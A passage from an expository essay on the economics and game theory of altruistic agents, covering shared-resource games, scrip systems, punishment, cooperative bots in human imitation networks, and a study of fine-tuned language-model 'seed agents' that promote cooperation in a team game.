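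| One | 1.430 | 1.531 | 2.96 |
| Both | 1.600 | – | 3.20 |

Making one agent altruistic raises both agents' payoffs, and making the second altruistic raises both again. An owner who cares only about their own payoff should therefore make their agent altruistic whatever the other owner does. Doing so raises their payoff from 1.389 to 1.430 if the other agent is self-interested, and from 1.531 to 1.600 if it is altruistic.

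Now suppose the two agents draw on a shared server. If they use amounts $x$ and $y$, the first receives $x(1 - x - y)$, so each unit of use is worth less as total use rises. These actions are substitutes. Two self-interested agents each use 1/3. If one becomes an altruist with $w = 0.5$, it cuts its use to 0.2, and the self-interested agent raises its own to 0.4, which offsets half of the altruist's reduction.

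| Altruists with $w = 0.5$ | Each altruist's payoff | Each unmodified agent's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| One | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Both | 0.122 | – | 0.245 |

Total welfare still rises, but the altruist is worse off, and the owners again face a prisoner's dilemma. Stronger altruism makes the split more unequal. A single altruist with $w = 1$ stops using the server. The unmodified agent then uses 0.5 and gets 0.25, the highest total the server can provide. Modifying just one agent is therefore enough to maximize total welfare here, but the altruist's owner gets nothing.

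### When the altruist gains too

For a slight change in behaviour, the response decides everything. A self-interested agent has already chosen the action that is best for it, so moving a little way from that action costs it almost nothing. What remains is the effect of the other agent's response:

$$\text{change in altruist's payoff} \approx \frac{\partial p}{\partial y} \times \frac{dy}{dx} \times \Delta x$$

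Here $p$ is the altruist's payoff, $\Delta x$ is the change in its action, and $dy/dx$ is how strongly the other agent responds. An altruist does more of whatever helps the other agent and less of whatever harms it, so if the two agents are in the same position, the first and third factors have the same sign. The altruist then gains if the actions are complements and loses if they are substitutes.

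The more altruistic an agent is, the more it loses by moving away from the action that is best for itself. In the library example, a single altruist does best for itself at an altruism weight of about 0.45, and above about 0.83 it ends up with less than the original 1.389.

The altruist's gain also shrinks in a larger group, because each unmodified agent responds to the average effort of everyone else. If ten agents maintain the library and each benefits from the average effort of the other nine, one altruist with $w = 0.25$ gets 1.383, slightly less than before. Two altruists get 1.403 each, and the other eight agents get 1.430. Modifying two of the ten agents is therefore enough for a Pareto improvement, although modifying all ten would give everyone 1.600.

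The unmodified agents must also be able to predict what the altruist will do or learn it from experience. If two agents meet only once and the unmodified one assumes that its partner is self-interested, it stays at an effort of 1.667. The altruist, expecting this, chooses 1.833. This benefits its partner, but the altruist's own payoff is only 1.375 because the partner does not raise its effort in return.

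Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, asked which preferences would succeed if agents acted rationally on their preferences but evolution judged them by their material success. They found that the answer depends on whether the agents' actions are complements or substitutes. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, the economists Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov later extended the model and showed that spite can be stable when agents' actions harm one another. The server example illustrates this. An agent with $w = -0.5$ uses more of the server, the other agent retreats, and the spiteful agent gets 0.122 while the other gets 0.082. (Whether altruists last in a changing population is a separate question, taken up later.)

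In both examples, giving the two agents the same weight raised total welfare. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) finds that, in the games it studies, raising a weight shared by everyone can lower total welfare only at an unstable equilibrium. That result doesn't cover groups in which only some agents are altruists.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Help can replace the recipient's own effort. Suppose agent B can spend 2 on a backup that prevents a loss of 10. If B has no backup, agent A can repair the damage at a cost of 4 to itself. A self-interested A would not make the repair, so B buys the backup. But if A's weight on B's losses is above 0.4, A counts B's loss of 10 as more than 4 and makes the repair. A self-interested B then doesn't buy the backup.

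| Altruists with $w = 1$ | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Making only A altruistic doubles the total cost from 2 to 4. If B is also altruistic, it buys the backup to spare A the repair, and the total returns to 2. Economists call A's predicament the *Samaritan's dilemma*.

Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, describes a model by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark in which both agents waste resources. Agent A, who partly cares about B, first decides how much of her wealth to consume. Agent B, who is selfish, then does the same with his, and A shares what she has left. B overspends because A will make up for it. A foresees this and overspends at the first stage so that she will have less to give away. Making A more altruistic can therefore make the outcome less efficient.

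The problem disappears if A can commit beforehand to making no repairs, which is easier to arrange for software than for a parent. But A would then also do nothing when B suffers a loss of 10 that no backup could have prevented, unless A can tell such losses from preventable ones.

### Favours paid for in tokens

The same kind of response can make an economy collapse. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, study agents that pay one another for favours, such as uploading a file, in an artificial currency called *scrip*. In each round, one agent wants a favour and needs a token to pay for it. Each of the others that is able to help decides whether to volunteer, and the system picks one volunteer at random. The requester gains, say, 1 unit of utility, while the helper loses 0.1 units and earns the token.

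An agent with few tokens wants to earn more in case it soon needs several favours, but one with many would rather put off working because it values distant favours less than present ones. So there is an equilibrium in which each agent volunteers only while it has fewer than a threshold number of tokens.

More tokens help at first because fewer agents run out. But beyond a critical amount, agents have all the tokens they want and nobody works. Kash and colleagues recount how a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill in Washington experienced both problems. When coupons were scarce, couples stayed at home to save them, so few babysitting jobs were available. The cooperative issued more coupons, which worked well until most couples felt they had enough and no longer wanted to babysit.

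An altruist in this model helps whether or not the requester can pay. Some users of the file-sharing network Gnutella behaved this way, with the top 1% of hosts supplying nearly half of the responses. If altruists serve a share $s$ of all requests, the other agents spend and earn tokens less often, so their savings last $1/(1-s)$ times as long, or twice as long at $s = 0.5$. A token earned today then pays for a favour further in the future, so agents lower their thresholds. Adding altruists therefore has the same effect as adding money, and enough of them will cause a crash.

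For unmodified agents that are all of one type, Kash and colleagues prove that welfare rises with $s$ until the crash. With the payoffs above, their measure of welfare per request is

$$s + 0.9(1-s)(1-z)$$

where $z$ is the share of agents without a token. The first term counts favours from altruists at their full value of 1, with no deduction for the altruists' work. Kash and colleagues leave out the altruists' welfare deliberately, because they are interested in the effect on everyone else. The table compares their measure with one that includes those costs, assuming that 10% of agents have no tokens.

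| Situation | Welfare per request, leaving out altruists' costs | Welfare per request, all costs included |
|---|---|---|
| No altruists | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Altruists serve 20%, others still work for tokens | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Altruists serve 20%, others have stopped working | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| All agents are altruists | – | 0.90 |

About half of the gain in the second row comes from work that altruists have taken over from others. The rest adds to total welfare and comes from favours for agents that had no token. If all agents are altruists, the system doesn't need tokens, and every request succeeds as long as someone can help.

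Kash and colleagues also calculate how many altruists it takes before no unmodified agent has any reason to work, whatever the others do. In their example, each agent can serve 1% of requests and makes one request a day. It discounts the future by 0.01% a day, so all its future requests together are worth as much as 10,000 requests today. With $n$ altruists, the chance that none of them can serve a given request is $0.99^n$. An agent can therefore gain at most $10{,}000 \times 0.99^n$ by working for tokens. With more than 1,145 altruists, this is less than the 0.1 it loses by serving a request. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the system.

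With that many altruists, though, the crash hardly affects the unmodified agents, because only about one request in 100,000 goes unserved. It is the altruists who suffer. In a network of 100,000 agents, each altruist would do about 87 favours a day, at a cost of 8.7, and receive one in return. A smaller number of altruists can harm the unmodified agents if it is enough to stop them from working but too few to replace them. With the figures in the table, a crash leaves unmodified agents worse off than they were without altruists unless the altruists serve more than 81% of requests.

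A system designer can prevent the crash by reducing the number of tokens as the number of altruists grows. Raising the price of a favour from one token to two has the same effect as halving the money supply. Agents then run short sooner and have a reason to work again. With this adjustment, welfare in Kash and colleagues' calculations keeps rising as altruists serve a larger share of requests. But the best money supply is just below the critical amount. A designer who aims for it may cause the crash by underestimating the number of altruists, so Kash and colleagues suggest leaving some margin.

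### Why altruists make weak threats

Self-interested agents that meet repeatedly can also sustain cooperation by threatening to punish those who defect, provided that they care enough about future rounds. Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, argues that altruism affects this cooperation in three ways, only one of which helps.

An altruist is less tempted to harm others, so a weaker threat is enough to deter it. But it is also less willing to punish, because it cares about the offender's welfare. Some punishments also hurt an altruist less. If the group fines it and shares out the money, for example, it takes some satisfaction in what the others receive. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain whenever these two effects on punishment together outweigh the reduced temptation to do harm.

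The shared server shows how strong the second effect can be. The two agents do best if each uses 1/4, which gives them 0.125 each. Either could get 0.141 for one round by using more. Suppose that if either does so, both act from then on as they would in a single round. Two self-interested agents would then get 0.111 each per round, and this threat is enough to deter overuse if they value the next round at more than about 53% of the current one.

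If one of the agents becomes an altruist with $w = 0.5$, the unmodified agent gets 0.160 in a single round, more than the 0.125 it gets by cooperating. Going back to single-round play would therefore reward it, so it won't accept an equal share, however patient it is. If the agents were already cooperating, making one an altruist lowers that agent's payoff from 0.125 to 0.080 and total welfare from 0.250 to 0.240. Bernheim and Stark expected this kind of problem in 1988. They wrote that others may see an altruist as a "softy" and not take his threats seriously (quoted in Povey's 2018 talk *The Limits to Altruism*).

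If both agents have $w = 0.5$, the temptation to overuse the server is a quarter as large as for self-interested agents. But the punishment shrinks almost as much, so the required patience falls only from 53% to 51%.

### Bottles on an island

Povey illustrates the general argument with an island whose inhabitants finish a beer one at a time. Each can walk to the bin, which lowers their own payoff by between 0 and 1 depending on the distance, or throw the bottle into someone's garden, which lowers the victim's payoff by 1. Nobody should throw, since the walk never lowers payoffs by more than the throw does. The islanders enforce this rule by throwing their bottles into an offender's garden.

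Someone who faces the longest walk saves 1 by throwing, and counts the victim's loss as $w$. The net temptation is $1 - w$. In punishment, each bottle costs the offender 1 but saves the thrower a walk of 1/2 on average, which the offender counts as $w/2$. If everyone who should punish does so, nobody breaks the rule as long as

$$1 - w \leq \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(1 - \frac{w}{2}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the value of the next round relative to the current one. Selfish islanders need a $\delta$ of at least 0.5. At $w = 0.42$, a $\delta$ of 0.42 is enough. Povey shows that this is the best level of altruism when all distances are equally likely. More altruistic islanders need more patience again, because those who are near the bin would rather walk there than hurt the offender.

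For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, the perfect outcome breaks down when altruism is almost full, but the loss is small. Even if nobody punishes anyone, an islander throws a bottle only when the walk costs more than $w$, and the average net loss per turn is $(1-w)^2/2$. This is 0.08 at $w = 0.6$ and 0.005 at $w = 0.9$. This result agrees with a theorem by Bernheim and Stark, reported by Povey, that outcomes in repeated games come arbitrarily close to the optimum as altruism becomes perfect. The danger is greater in the middle of the range. Stark worried that human groups would have to pass through it because altruism has to grow gradually. A software designer who controls all the agents can skip the middle and set $w = 1$.

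Everyone on the island has the same weight. To study mixed groups, Povey uses a shorter version in which two people take turns in random order and a third is a bystander. If both are selfish, the second will throw a bottle at someone whatever the first does, and will aim at the first if the first has thrown one. The first therefore doesn't throw a bottle, and the second hits the bystander. When the walk reduces the walker's payoff by 0.075, the expected payoffs are as follows.

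| Altruists among the two | Each altruist | Each selfish player | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 | −1.00 | −0.93 |
| One | −0.50 | 0.08 | −0.50 | −0.93 |
| Both | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One altruist achieves nothing for the group as a whole. If the altruist goes first, it behaves well, but the selfish player still hits the bystander. If the altruist goes second, the selfish player has no punishment to fear and hits the altruist. Half of the bystander's expected loss has moved to the altruist, and the selfish player is better off. (Because an altruist here is anyone whose weight exceeds the cost of the walk, even $w = 0.08$ is enough to produce this result.)

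### A little altruism and lower contributions

People in the island model punish to save themselves a walk, but real people often punish free riders out of anger, even at a cost to themselves. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models a public goods game with this motive. Each agent chooses a contribution $e$ between 0 and 1, which costs it $e^2/2$ and benefits everyone. The agents then see what the others contributed and can pay to punish them.

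How much an agent cares about another's payoff depends on the other's contribution:

$$a + \lambda(2e - 1)$$

Here $a$ is unconditional altruism and $\lambda$ is *reciprocity*, the tendency to like contributors and dislike free riders. When this sum is negative, the agent is willing to pay to hurt the other. To escape punishment, an agent must therefore contribute at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{a}{2\lambda}$$

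Altruism lowers the minimum contribution needed to escape punishment. Hwang and Bowles show that as altruism increases from a very low level, contributions first rise, then fall over a middle range in which everyone contributes only this minimum, and then rise again. The middle range is wider if reciprocity is stronger.

Their formulas give the results below for ten agents with $\lambda = 0.1$, where each unit contributed is worth 0.3 to every agent. The model divides $a$ equally among the nine other agents, so $w = a/9$.

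| Altruism weight $w$ of all ten | Contribution | Payoff of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

Agents with neither altruism nor reciprocity would also contribute 0.30. A tiny amount of altruism thus eliminates the entire increase in contributions that the threat of punishment had produced, and $w$ has to reach about 0.07 before contributions return to their level without altruism. The last row is outside the range that Hwang and Bowles consider, since they keep $a$ below 1, which means a $w$ below 0.11 in a group of ten. This restriction makes altruism look more harmful than it needs to be, because a designer who can choose $w = 0.25$ will get full contributions without any punishment.

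Some evidence suggests that altruistic people do punish less. In one experiment that Hwang and Bowles cite, American students whose altruism was one standard deviation higher spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. This effect is small and much weaker than the trade-off in the model. The assumption that people punish out of anger has better support. In an experiment by Fudenberg and Pathak, participants paid to punish free riders even though the free riders would learn of it only after the game, too late to change their behaviour.

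Software agents need not punish for this reason, because a designer can build an agent that punishes only when it expects punishment to improve the offender's behaviour. Hwang and Bowles note that altruism might then strengthen punishment, because an altruist also values what the rest of the group gains from the improvement. They consider this motive implausible in people, but it is a natural one to build into a planning agent.

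### Altruists who still punish

Carpenter and colleagues (2009) use the term *strong reciprocators* for team members who contribute and also punish shirkers, even though punishing leaves them worse off. Hwang and Bowles tested whether altruists who also have this reciprocity motive would prevent the drop in contributions, mixing them with selfish agents who never punish. Contributions still fell as altruism increased over a middle range, and a larger share of altruistic punishers made that range wider.

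In the ten-agent example, suppose five agents punish and five are self-interested. If the punishers have no altruism, the self-interested agents contribute 0.41 each. If the punishers have $w = 0.004$, they are more forgiving, and the self-interested agents take advantage of this by contributing only 0.30 each, the same as if nobody punished.

Hwang and Bowles suggest giving altruism and reciprocity to different agents. If the altruists would never have punished anyone, their altruism can't weaken punishment, so more of it should only help. Hwang and Bowles didn't work out this case, but their formulas allow a rough check. If the five punishers have no altruism and three of the five self-interested agents become altruists with $w = 0.25$ and no reciprocity, these three contribute 0.98 each, while the other two still contribute 0.41 each for fear of punishment. Each altruist loses about 0.39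 through its extra effort but gains about 0.51 from the three increases, and all ten agents are better off.

The average contribution in this mixed group is 0.57. If the designer spread the same total altruism evenly over ten agents who all punish, the average would be about 0.50. Concentrating altruism in a few agents who leave the punishing to others is therefore better than making everyone slightly altruistic, though not as good as giving all ten a weight of 0.25. This result also fits the earlier one from the apple-gathering game Harvest, in which the single agent that helped its group most fined others out of envy.

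A designer could also separate the two traits within one agent by fixing in advance how it will respond to a breach. On the shared server, an altruist that always responds to overuse by using 1/3 itself poses the same threat as a self-interested agent, so a patient partner will again accept an equal share. The commitment has to be firm, because an altruist with $w = 0.5$ that expects its partner to use 1/3 would rather use only 1/4. Even with the commitment, this pair does no better than two patient self-interested agents, which already share the server optimally.

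Hwang and Bowles point out that an increase in altruism could not reduce contributions if agents rewarded high contributors instead of punishing low ones. An altruist is glad to see a contributor do well, so its promises of reward are more credible and its threats of punishment less so.

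## Cooperative bots in networks of people who imitate each other

Most of the self-interested agents discussed so far work out which action serves them best. People often copy someone who seems to be doing well instead. *Evolutionary game theory* studies how behaviour spreads in populations whose members copy each other like this. A designer can add bots that never copy anyone, and their fixed behaviour affects what the people around them earn and imitate.

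In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) calculated how many cooperative bots a social network needs before cooperation becomes common among the people in it. They also found that adding bots beyond a certain share reduces cooperation.

### Copying on a network

In the model, everyone has $k$ neighbours. A cooperator gives up $c$ for each neighbour to provide that neighbour with $b$, while a defector does nothing. The main simulation uses $k = 4$, $b = 1.4$ and $c = 0.4$, so two neighbours who both cooperate each gain 1 from their link.

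At each step, a randomly chosen person copies the strategy of one of their neighbours and is more likely to pick a neighbour with a high payoff. Very rarely, the person chooses a strategy at random instead. Because strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, cooperators tend to end up next to other cooperators. When someone could copy either a cooperator or a defector, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That extra neighbour adds 1.4 to the cooperator's payoff, but the cooperator's own cooperation subtracts $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$, so the defector's payoff is 0.2 higher. In general, a network without bots favours cooperation only if $b > kc$.

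Now suppose bots occupy a share $p$ of the positions, chosen at random. Fu and colleagues compare two kinds. *Neutral* bots have no effect on anyone's payoff, so a cooperator keeps the 0.4 it would have given up for a human neighbour. *Rewarding* bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so a cooperator gains 1 from each of them and a defector gains nothing.

One of the cooperator's four links leads to the person who is deciding whom to copy, and each of the other three leads to a bot with probability $p$. Neutral bots therefore save the cooperator $3p \times 0.4$ on average, which closes the gap of 0.2 when $p$ is 1/6, or about 17%. Rewarding bots save it the same amount and add $3p \times 1$, so 1/21, or about 5%, is enough. For any $k$, $b$ and $c$ with $b < kc$, the thresholds are

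$$p_{\text{rewarding}} = \frac{(c/b)k - 1}{k-1} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{(c/b)k - 1}{(c/b)(k-1)}$$

Above these thresholds, people cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

Neither kind of bot behaves like an altruist. An altruist with $w$ above 2/7 would help every neighbour, including defectors, because it counts the neighbour's gain as $1.4w$ and its own loss as 0.4. The general formula in the paper implies that such bots never raise cooperation above one half, however many there are. A cooperator still loses 0.4 by helping such a neighbour, a defector receives the same 1.4 without helping, and the gap of 0.2 remains. Even neutral bots, which help nobody, promote cooperation more than unconditional altruists do in this model.

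### The optimal share of bots

In simulations with 800 positions, cooperation was highest when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. This share was somewhat lower for rewarding bots than for neutral ones. For these simulation settings, the paper's formula gives the following levels of cooperation among people.

| Share of bots | Neutral bots | Rewarding bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 10% | 47% | 58% |
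| 20% | 51% | 69% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 50% | 56% | 77% |
| 60% | 55% | 73% |
| 80% | 53% | 61% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the decline to people losing contact with each other. Bots at first shield cooperators from defectors, but too many of them break up groups of cooperators and cut the links through which defectors could learn to cooperate. In the formula, someone with only one human neighbour can copy only that person, so payoffs no longer influence the choice. Among people with at least one human neighbour, 16% have only one when bots fill 40% of the network, and 69% do when bots fill 80%.

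Cooperation therefore drifts back towards 50%, the level chance would produce, rather than to the 42% of a network without bots. The formula becomes less accurate once bots outnumber people, so the last two rows are rough.

The optimal share of bots also depends on the game and on how strongly the bots reward cooperation. Fu and colleagues derive their formulas for weak selection, where payoffs barely affect whom people copy. In the simulations, one extra unit of payoff makes a neighbour only about 0.2% more attractive to copy. They caution that payoffs may matter much more in reality. In further simulations, language-model agents replaced the simple bots, and there was again a minimum and an optimal share, which depended on how strictly the agents policed defectors.

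### More cooperation is not always more welfare

The long-run level of cooperation does not measure how much people earn. In this game, each act of cooperation creates a net gain of 1, so if a share $x$ of people cooperate, a person gains $4(1-p)x$ on average from human neighbours. Rewarding bots add $4px$, and neutral bots add nothing.

The model assigns no payoff to the bots. The last column below is based on the assumption that they earn what a person would in their place and cooperate with one another.

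| Share of bots | Average person, neutral bots | Average person, rewarding bots | Average position, rewarding bots included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 100% | – | – | 4.0 |

With neutral bots in 40% of the positions, people cooperate more than they would without bots but earn less, because they have fewer partners to cooperate with. Rewarding bots make people better off, and the best share for people is still about 40%. But if the bots act for owners whose payoffs also count, the average payoff is highest when bots fill every position, even though cooperation among the few remaining people declines as bots approach that share.

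He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, found a similar conflict when payoffs strongly influence whom people copy. People on a 100-by-100 grid play with their eight nearest neighbours. The bots don't play, but each raises or lowers the payoff of every person next to it by a fixed amount, whether that person cooperates or defects.

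In the easier of the two games studied, 58% of people cooperate without bots. Bots that subtract 1 from each neighbour's payoff can raise this to full cooperation. Most early cooperators switch to defecting, leaving only a few small clusters of cooperators. The bots therefore mainly lower defectors' payoffs, which lets the clusters expand. A bot share of 10% is enough to keep cooperation high. Bots that add 1 to each neighbour's payoff mostly help defectors, so cooperation ends up below 58%.

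Two cooperators gain 1 each here as well, so the average person earns $8 \times 0.58 \approx 4.6$ without bots. If everyone cooperates and 10% of positions hold harmful bots, the average is $8 \times 0.9 - 8 \times 0.1 = 6.4$. At 25% it would be 4, less than the 4.6 without bots, even though everyone still cooperates. In the harder game, generous bots do not sustain any cooperation, but average payoffs rise because the bots give people gains directly. The model does not count what whoever provides those gains gives up.

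### Helping everyone or only cooperators

Unconditional altruists look better if people can also copy the bots. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) compare "Samaritan" bots, which always cooperate, with "Discriminatory" bots, which cooperate only with cooperators. In their basic model, everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma with everyone else. A person then compares their average payoff with another agent's and may copy that agent. The probability of copying follows the same formula as the noisy moves in Schelling's city, with the difference in payoffs in place of $\Delta$ and the strength of selection, $\beta$, in place of $1/T$.

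When people choose whom to copy almost at random, they can copy a Samaritan bot's cooperation even though defectors get higher payoffs than the bot. A Discriminatory bot makes cooperation more rewarding, but it is not a role model for defectors because they see it defect.

The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the number of bots needed among 100 people before the model favours cooperation, if a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2.

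| Strength of selection $\beta$ | Chance of copying an agent that earns 1 less | Samaritan bots needed | Discriminatory bots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 3 | 102 |
| 1 | 27% | 58 | 102 |
| 5 | 0.7% | over 5,000 | 102 |

Three altruists are enough in the first row only because people imitate them almost half the time despite their lower payoffs. A designer would need evidence that people behave this way before relying on so few altruists. The result for discriminatory bots doesn't depend on this assumption, but without a network to help cooperators cluster, these bots have to outnumber the people. Booker and colleagues also assume that these bots always know in advance what the other player will do.

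Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, study the ultimatum game, in which a *proposer* offers part of a sum of money to a *receiver*. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Proposers in the model offer either 50% or 10%. Some receivers accept either offer, while others insist on 50%. There are 100 people in each role, and they copy successful agents in the same role.

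Under very strong selection, AI proposers that always offer half do not make human proposers or receivers fair. It takes at least 58 AI receivers that refuse low offers to make fairness the norm in both groups. Eight AI proposers can do the same if they offer half only to receivers who would refuse less, because receivers then earn more by insisting on a fair offer. Under weak selection, one AI receiver that refuses low offers is enough.

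However, fair offers don't raise total welfare. An accepted offer always divides the same sum, so raising the offer from 10% to 50% only moves 40% of the sum from the proposer to the receiver. Refusals along the way destroy the whole sum. Song and colleagues add that deploying the AI agents also has a cost, which could lower welfare even where fairness improves. The model therefore shows how a few agents can change a norm, but not that they benefit everyone.

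### Experiments with people

People don't always copy their most successful neighbour, so the models need testing. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 play ten rounds of an online public goods game. Each player shared contributions with five neighbours. In some groups, a computer secretly played four positions and always contributed everything.

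When the researchers spread out the four generous computer players so that nearly every person had exactly one as a neighbour, the other 20 players contributed more than in all-human groups. Computer players that contributed nothing had the opposite effect. The researchers then placed the four generous players in two adjacent pairs. People with two generous neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one, which Suri and Watts interpret as free riding. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in all-human groups. Generosity spread only to direct neighbours, so a designer who wanted to reach a whole network this way would have to place an altruist next to everyone.

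*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes longer games with 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. A few pairs of players per round could also make or break a link. In most conditions, the researchers added 16 bots, one linked to each person.

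Neither bots that always cooperated nor bots that played *tit-for-tat*, repeating what the human neighbour did in the previous round, noticeably slowed the usual decline in cooperation. Other bots always cooperated and also offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a link to another person, and their effect depended on the kind of change they offered.

| Bots in the group | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
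|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 36% |
| Offer to change a random link | 67% | 68% |
| Offer a new link to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
| Offer to cut a link to a defector | 60% | 79% |

Each row averages only eight groups, and the starting levels differ by chance, but the gap between the last two rows is large. Offering new links to cooperators gave defectors more people to exploit. Cutting links to defectors allowed cooperators to cluster, and they gradually earned more than defectors. These groups had fewer links than groups without bots at first, but about as many by the end. Since they also had twice as much cooperation, people in them probably gained about twice as much from one another in the last round. The bots worked just as well when people knew which players were bots and which offers came from them.

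A single bot with five links also raised cooperation in a group of 16. It cut its links to defectors and formed links with cooperators, then offered those cooperators the chance to drop any defecting neighbours. Once they had no defecting neighbours, it introduced them to more cooperators. Introductions had backfired when bots made them indiscriminately from the start, but they helped at this later stage.

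The failure of the tit-for-tat bots is consistent with Fu and colleagues' formula. With a cost of half the benefit and an average of 5.4 neighbours, the formula gives a threshold of about 39% for rewarding bots, but bots made up only 18% of the average person's neighbours. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes a network whose links never change. Still, the experiment suggests that a designer with only a few bots can achieve more by changing who interacts with whom than by making the bots generous.

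How people respond also depends on the bots' character and on who the people are. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 participants, people could communicate with language-model agents before playing a social dilemma with them. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as often as they did with other humans, even though these agents sometimes broke promises to cooperate. A more altruistic agent therefore doesn't guarantee a more cooperative response.

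*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared how about 600 people in Japan and about 600 in the United States played two-player games. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with people, but the Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people. The number of bots needed could therefore differ between countries even if the network and the payoffs are the same.

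Replacing the people with language models could change the result again. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* adapted a well-known experiment in which players are arranged in a ring and interact only with their nearest neighbors. These fixed links can sustain cooperation among people, but they did not sustain it among the models.

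## Language-model agents: training a few to influence the rest

The bots in the network experiments changed people's behaviour by changing how much those people earned or whom they met. Language-model agents can also argue, and if one can persuade its teammates to cooperate, a designer might change a whole group by training a single member, even when the others belong to someone else. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once* with *seed agents*, which are trained to cooperate and then try to influence the unmodified agents around them.

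### A prisoner's dilemma between teams

The main experiment uses the Red-Black Game, a group exercise from a 1969 training handbook. Two teams of five agents play ten rounds, and in each round a team either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the row team's score.

| | Other team cooperates | Other team defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −6, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, −6 | −3, −3 |

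Whatever the other team does, cooperating lowers a team's own score by 3 and raises the other team's by 9. Rounds 5, 8 and 10 count three, five and ten times as much as the rest. The two teams can therefore score at most 150 points together, 40% of them in the last round.

Before each choice, team members take turns recommending an action and giving reasons, which all their teammates can read. Then they vote simultaneously, and the majority decides. In later rounds the agents see only the result of the previous round, not the earlier discussion. Hsing and colleagues presented the same kind of payoffs in eight stories, such as one about a pandemic in which countries can share vaccines or keep them.

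To build a seed, the researchers first compared seven models as players. They chose Kimi-K2, which averaged 127 of the possible 150 points, to teach Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model that averaged 25. Kimi-K2 wrote example answers for 10,000 simulated games against opponents with various strategies, including one that always defected. Each answer had to analyse the situation, respond to earlier speakers, argue from the welfare of both teams and end with a vote to cooperate, even if the other team had just defected. A filter removed answers that reasoned about retaliation. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B to imitate the remaining answers, and its scores on standard tests of mathematics and programming hardly changed.

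### One seed or five

The researchers placed between zero and five seeds in a team and filled the other places with unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B. They tested these teams on three stories not used in training. As a control, they repeated the experiment with agents trained by the same method on about 10,600 general reasoning examples, far fewer than the 300,000 the paper lists for the seeds.

| Trained agents among five | Cooperation with seeds | Cooperation with the reasoning-trained control |
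|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | 25% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 35% |
| 3 | 89% | 30% |
| 4 | 98% | 29% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 31% |

One seed more than doubled cooperation, but a team of five seeds cooperated far more often than a team with one. Teams with four seeds cooperated slightly more often than teams with five, so replacing the last agent probably makes no real difference. Hsing and colleagues instead describe the rise as steady all the way to five, which would make modifying everyone the best option.

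The control suggests that the content of the training matters, since five reasoning-trained agents cooperated barely more than five unmodified ones. But a single reasoning-trained agent raised cooperation by 16 points, almost half the rise that a single seed produced. Either some of the seed's effect comes from adding any fine-tuned agent to the team, or the results vary a good deal by chance, which is plausible with ten games for each story and type of team.

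The argument for training only a minority therefore has to be that it is cheaper or that it can influence agents the designer can't train. The first argument is weaker, because once a designer has trained one seed, copying its weights into four more agents costs almost nothing. A designer who controls the whole team has little reason to stop at one. But a designer can't retrain agents that belong to other people, and may still be able to put a seed in the same conversation.

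### Cooperation by whom, and for whose benefit

A team that cooperates more doesn't necessarily score more points. According to an appendix, the opponent in the main experiments always defected, so each act of cooperation takes points from the seed's own team, including its unmodified members, and gives three times as many to the defectors. The table converts the cooperation rates into points, assuming that a team is equally likely to cooperate in every round. The last column shows the points if the other team instead has the same members and cooperates just as often.

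| Seeds | Own team, opponent always defects | Opponent that always defects | Both together | Each team, if both have the same members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −94 | −19 | −113 | −38 |
| 1 | −122 | 65 | −57 | 18 |
| 5 | −147 | 140 | −7 | 68 |

If only one team has seeds and the other always defects, total welfare rises, but one seed leaves its four unmodified teammates worse off, and five seeds leave the team even worse off. If both teams have one seed, everyone gains, and everyone gains more if all ten agents are seeds. Whether a seed benefits everyone therefore depends on what happens in the other team, which it can't talk to.

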